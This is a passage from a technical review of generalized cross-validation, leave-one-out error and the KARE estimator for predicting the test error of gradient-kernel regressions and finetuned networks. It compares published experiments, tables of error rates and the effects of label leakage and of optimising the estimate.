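The norm in the last column is the length of the regression's weight vector divided by $\sqrt N$. Many theoretical bounds on test error grow with this norm, but in these experiments the norm rose and the error fell as the amount of data increased, so the two were negatively correlated.

The estimate from eigenvalues alone did worse than GCV, even though Wei and colleagues fitted its two constants, the strengths of the signal and the noise, to the measured test errors. It does not account for how well the labels align with the leading eigenvectors, which the regression learns first. On CIFAR-10, for example, the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel fell off more slowly than those of the untrained one, which by itself would increase the error. But the labels aligned better with the pretrained kernel's leading eigenvectors, and its error fell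 as $N^{-0.162}$, compared with $N^{-0.059}$ for the untrained kernel.

GCV also predicted these rates of improvement fairly well. For the best penalty at each dataset size, it predicted an exponent of 0.182 on CIFAR-10, compared with a measured 0.162. The predicted and measured exponents were both 0.124 on CIFAR-100, and on Food-101 GCV predicted 0.085 compared with a measured 0.099.

#### Why the formula works

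Wei and colleagues explain the accuracy of GCV with random matrix theory. They assume that regression on $N$ items with penalty $\lambda$ behaves like regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty $\kappa$. The average in the GCV formula is then an estimate of $\lambda/\kappa$, and the test error is about $(\kappa/\lambda)^2$ times the training error. In the three-point example, $\kappa$ would be about 1.8, and the test error would be about 3.3 times the training error.

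Under this assumption they prove that GCV is close to the true error, but the theorem does not cover their experiments well. With $\lambda$ as defined above, their bound on the difference includes a term roughly proportional to $\sqrt N/\lambda$. This term grows with the dataset size because they used the same range of penalties throughout. Their measurements are therefore better evidence for GCV than the theorem is.

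#### The finetuned networks

All of this concerns the regression. Wei and colleagues also finetuned the pretrained networks, which means that they trained all the weights further on the new dataset. The finetuned networks misclassified fewer test images than the kernel regressions did:

| Dataset | Finetuned network | Gradient-kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
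| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% |

A perfect estimate of the regression's error would thus overstate the network's error by 19 to 56 per cent and put the two hardest datasets in the wrong order. GCV also estimates squared error, so it takes another step to get the misclassification rate, which most people want.

### Leave-one-out error as a test set

*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) used the exact LOO error instead of GCV. It also gave a formula for LOO accuracy, which is the fraction of training items whose true class gets the highest predicted value when the item is left out of training. This is closer to what people report for classifiers.

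Most of Bachmann and colleagues' experiments used the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with five layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the LOO loss and accuracy followed the test values closely from about 500 training images, and very precisely at 20,000. In another test with 20,000 images, they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, and the LOO error matched the test error almost perfectly at every noise level. However, they scored the LOO predictions against the original labels, which someone with a noisy dataset would not have. The experiment confirms that the formula is accurate, but it doesn't provide a way to measure error on clean labels from noisy labels alone.

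They also reproduced double descent, in which test error rises sharply when a model has just enough features to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. With 5,000 MNIST images and a network that trained only its output layer, both the test error and the LOO error spiked at a width of about 5,000. Training error can't reveal this spike because it falls to zero there.

In the experiment closest to ordinary practice, Bachmann and colleagues took four image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the top layer of each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They repeated this with networks whose other layers had random weights.

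| Network | Pretrained: test accuracy | Pretrained: LOO accuracy | Random: test accuracy | Random: LOO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| VGG16 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 49.9 |

The estimates are within two percentage points of the test accuracy in every case. They predict the error of a finite network here only because the network and the kernel regression are the same model. The lower layers are frozen, so training the top layer by least squares is regression on fixed features. Bachmann and colleagues did not test a finite network with all its layers trained.

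Near-copies in the training set make LOO errors too small (see the section on influential training points), and they also make GCV too small. Leaving out all the copies of an item together avoids this. Ginsbourger and Schärer published a closed formula for leaving out groups in 2021, but Bachmann and colleagues later preferred LOO to leaving out larger groups because they believed that only LOO had such a formula.

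### When the network has learned from the same labels

Both estimates assume that the kernel does not depend on the labels. This holds for an infinite-width kernel, a network's initial kernel, and a kernel pretrained on other data. The final kernel of a network trained on the same items violates the assumption, because its features already contain information from the labels.

An extreme example shows how large the error can be. Take 100 training items whose labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Suppose a network memorises them by learning a feature $g$ that equals the label at every training item, and its kernel is $g(x)g(x')$, plus 1 if the two inputs are identical. With $\lambda=1$, the LOO prediction for each item is 0.98 times its label, and both GCV and the LOO error are 0.0004. At new inputs, $g$ is unrelated to the label. If $g$ is +1 or −1 at random there, the true mean squared error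 is 1.96. The LOO error is far too low because $g$ still depends on the label left out of the regression.

Bachmann and colleagues mention this danger for their pretrained networks, and take the close agreement in the table as reassurance. But those networks learned their features from ImageNet labels, so the CIFAR-10 labels could not have leaked into the kernel. The same is true of the kernels Wei and colleagues used. Neither study measures how far off the estimates would be for a final kernel evaluated on the network's own training set.

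Using the initial kernel avoids the leak but describes a different model, because the network learns features during training that this kernel lacks. Vyas and colleagues found that a network's error can also fall faster with more data than its initial kernel's error does. If the two errors fell as $N^{-0.3}$ and $N^{-0.2}$, for example, a hundred times as much data would divide the network's error by 4.0 and the kernel's by 2.5. GCV could therefore predict the kernel's improvement perfectly and still predict the network's poorly.

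One could also run the regression with the final kernel on new labelled data. The estimate would then be fair, and the regression might be nearly as accurate as the network, but one could use the same data to measure the network's error directly. These formulas therefore don't replace a test set for a network that has learned its features from the available labels. They are more useful before training, for example to compare pretrained networks as starting points for a new task, although the regressions may rank differently from the finetuned networks.

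### Training a network to minimise the estimate

If the estimate predicts the regression's test error, one can also choose the kernel that makes it small. Schwab and colleagues did this in 2025 with the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues had proposed in 2020:

$$\text{KARE} = \frac{\frac1n\, y^\top\big(\frac1n K + zI\big)^{-2}y}{\Big(\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\frac1n K+zI\big)^{-1}\Big)^2}.$$

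Schwab and colleagues call KARE closely related to GCV, and for a positive penalty the two are equal, with $\lambda = nz$. This is because the squared penalty in the training error cancels the one in the denominator. On the three-point example, $z=1/3$ gives 0.41 again.

Schwab and colleagues adjust the network's weights to reduce the KARE of its gradient kernel, rather than the error of its output as in ordinary training. They then make predictions by kernel ridge regression with the resulting kernel, without using the network's output.

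In simulations with 1,000 training points, the KARE-trained kernel had lower test error in every setting than an ordinarily trained network or regression on that network's final kernel. With its best ridge penalty, it also outperformed both alternatives when trained on 1,000 examples from MNIST (telling 7s from 9s) or from a particle-physics dataset, for networks of two or four layers.

The gain was small on 121 UCI classification datasets. KARE-trained kernels averaged 85.45 per cent accuracy, 0.3 points above ordinary final kernels, which were almost six points above the networks. KARE-trained kernels reached at least 95 per cent of the best method's accuracy on six more datasets than ordinary final kernels did, but reached at least 90 per cent of it on one fewer. Most of the advantage over networks therefore comes from using a trained gradient kernel, not from the new objective.

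Even the gap between the kernels and the networks is uncertain. The networks' figure apparently comes from an earlier benchmark rather than from the networks these kernels were derived from. Schwab and colleagues also chose each kernel's settings by test accuracy, which favours the kernels. Choosing the settings with the lowest KARE would have removed this bias and tested the estimate at the same time.

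Minimising KARE also makes it a less reliable estimate of test error. The kernel in the coin-flip example has a KARE of 0.0004, so an optimiser with enough freedom could move towards kernels that just memorise the labels. The test results suggest that this did not ruin the kernels in practice. But Schwab and colleagues do not report how close the minimised KARE came to the test error. After hundreds of optimisation steps, the minimised KARE is best treated as a training loss. Reporting both numbers would show how well KARE still estimates test error after optimisation.
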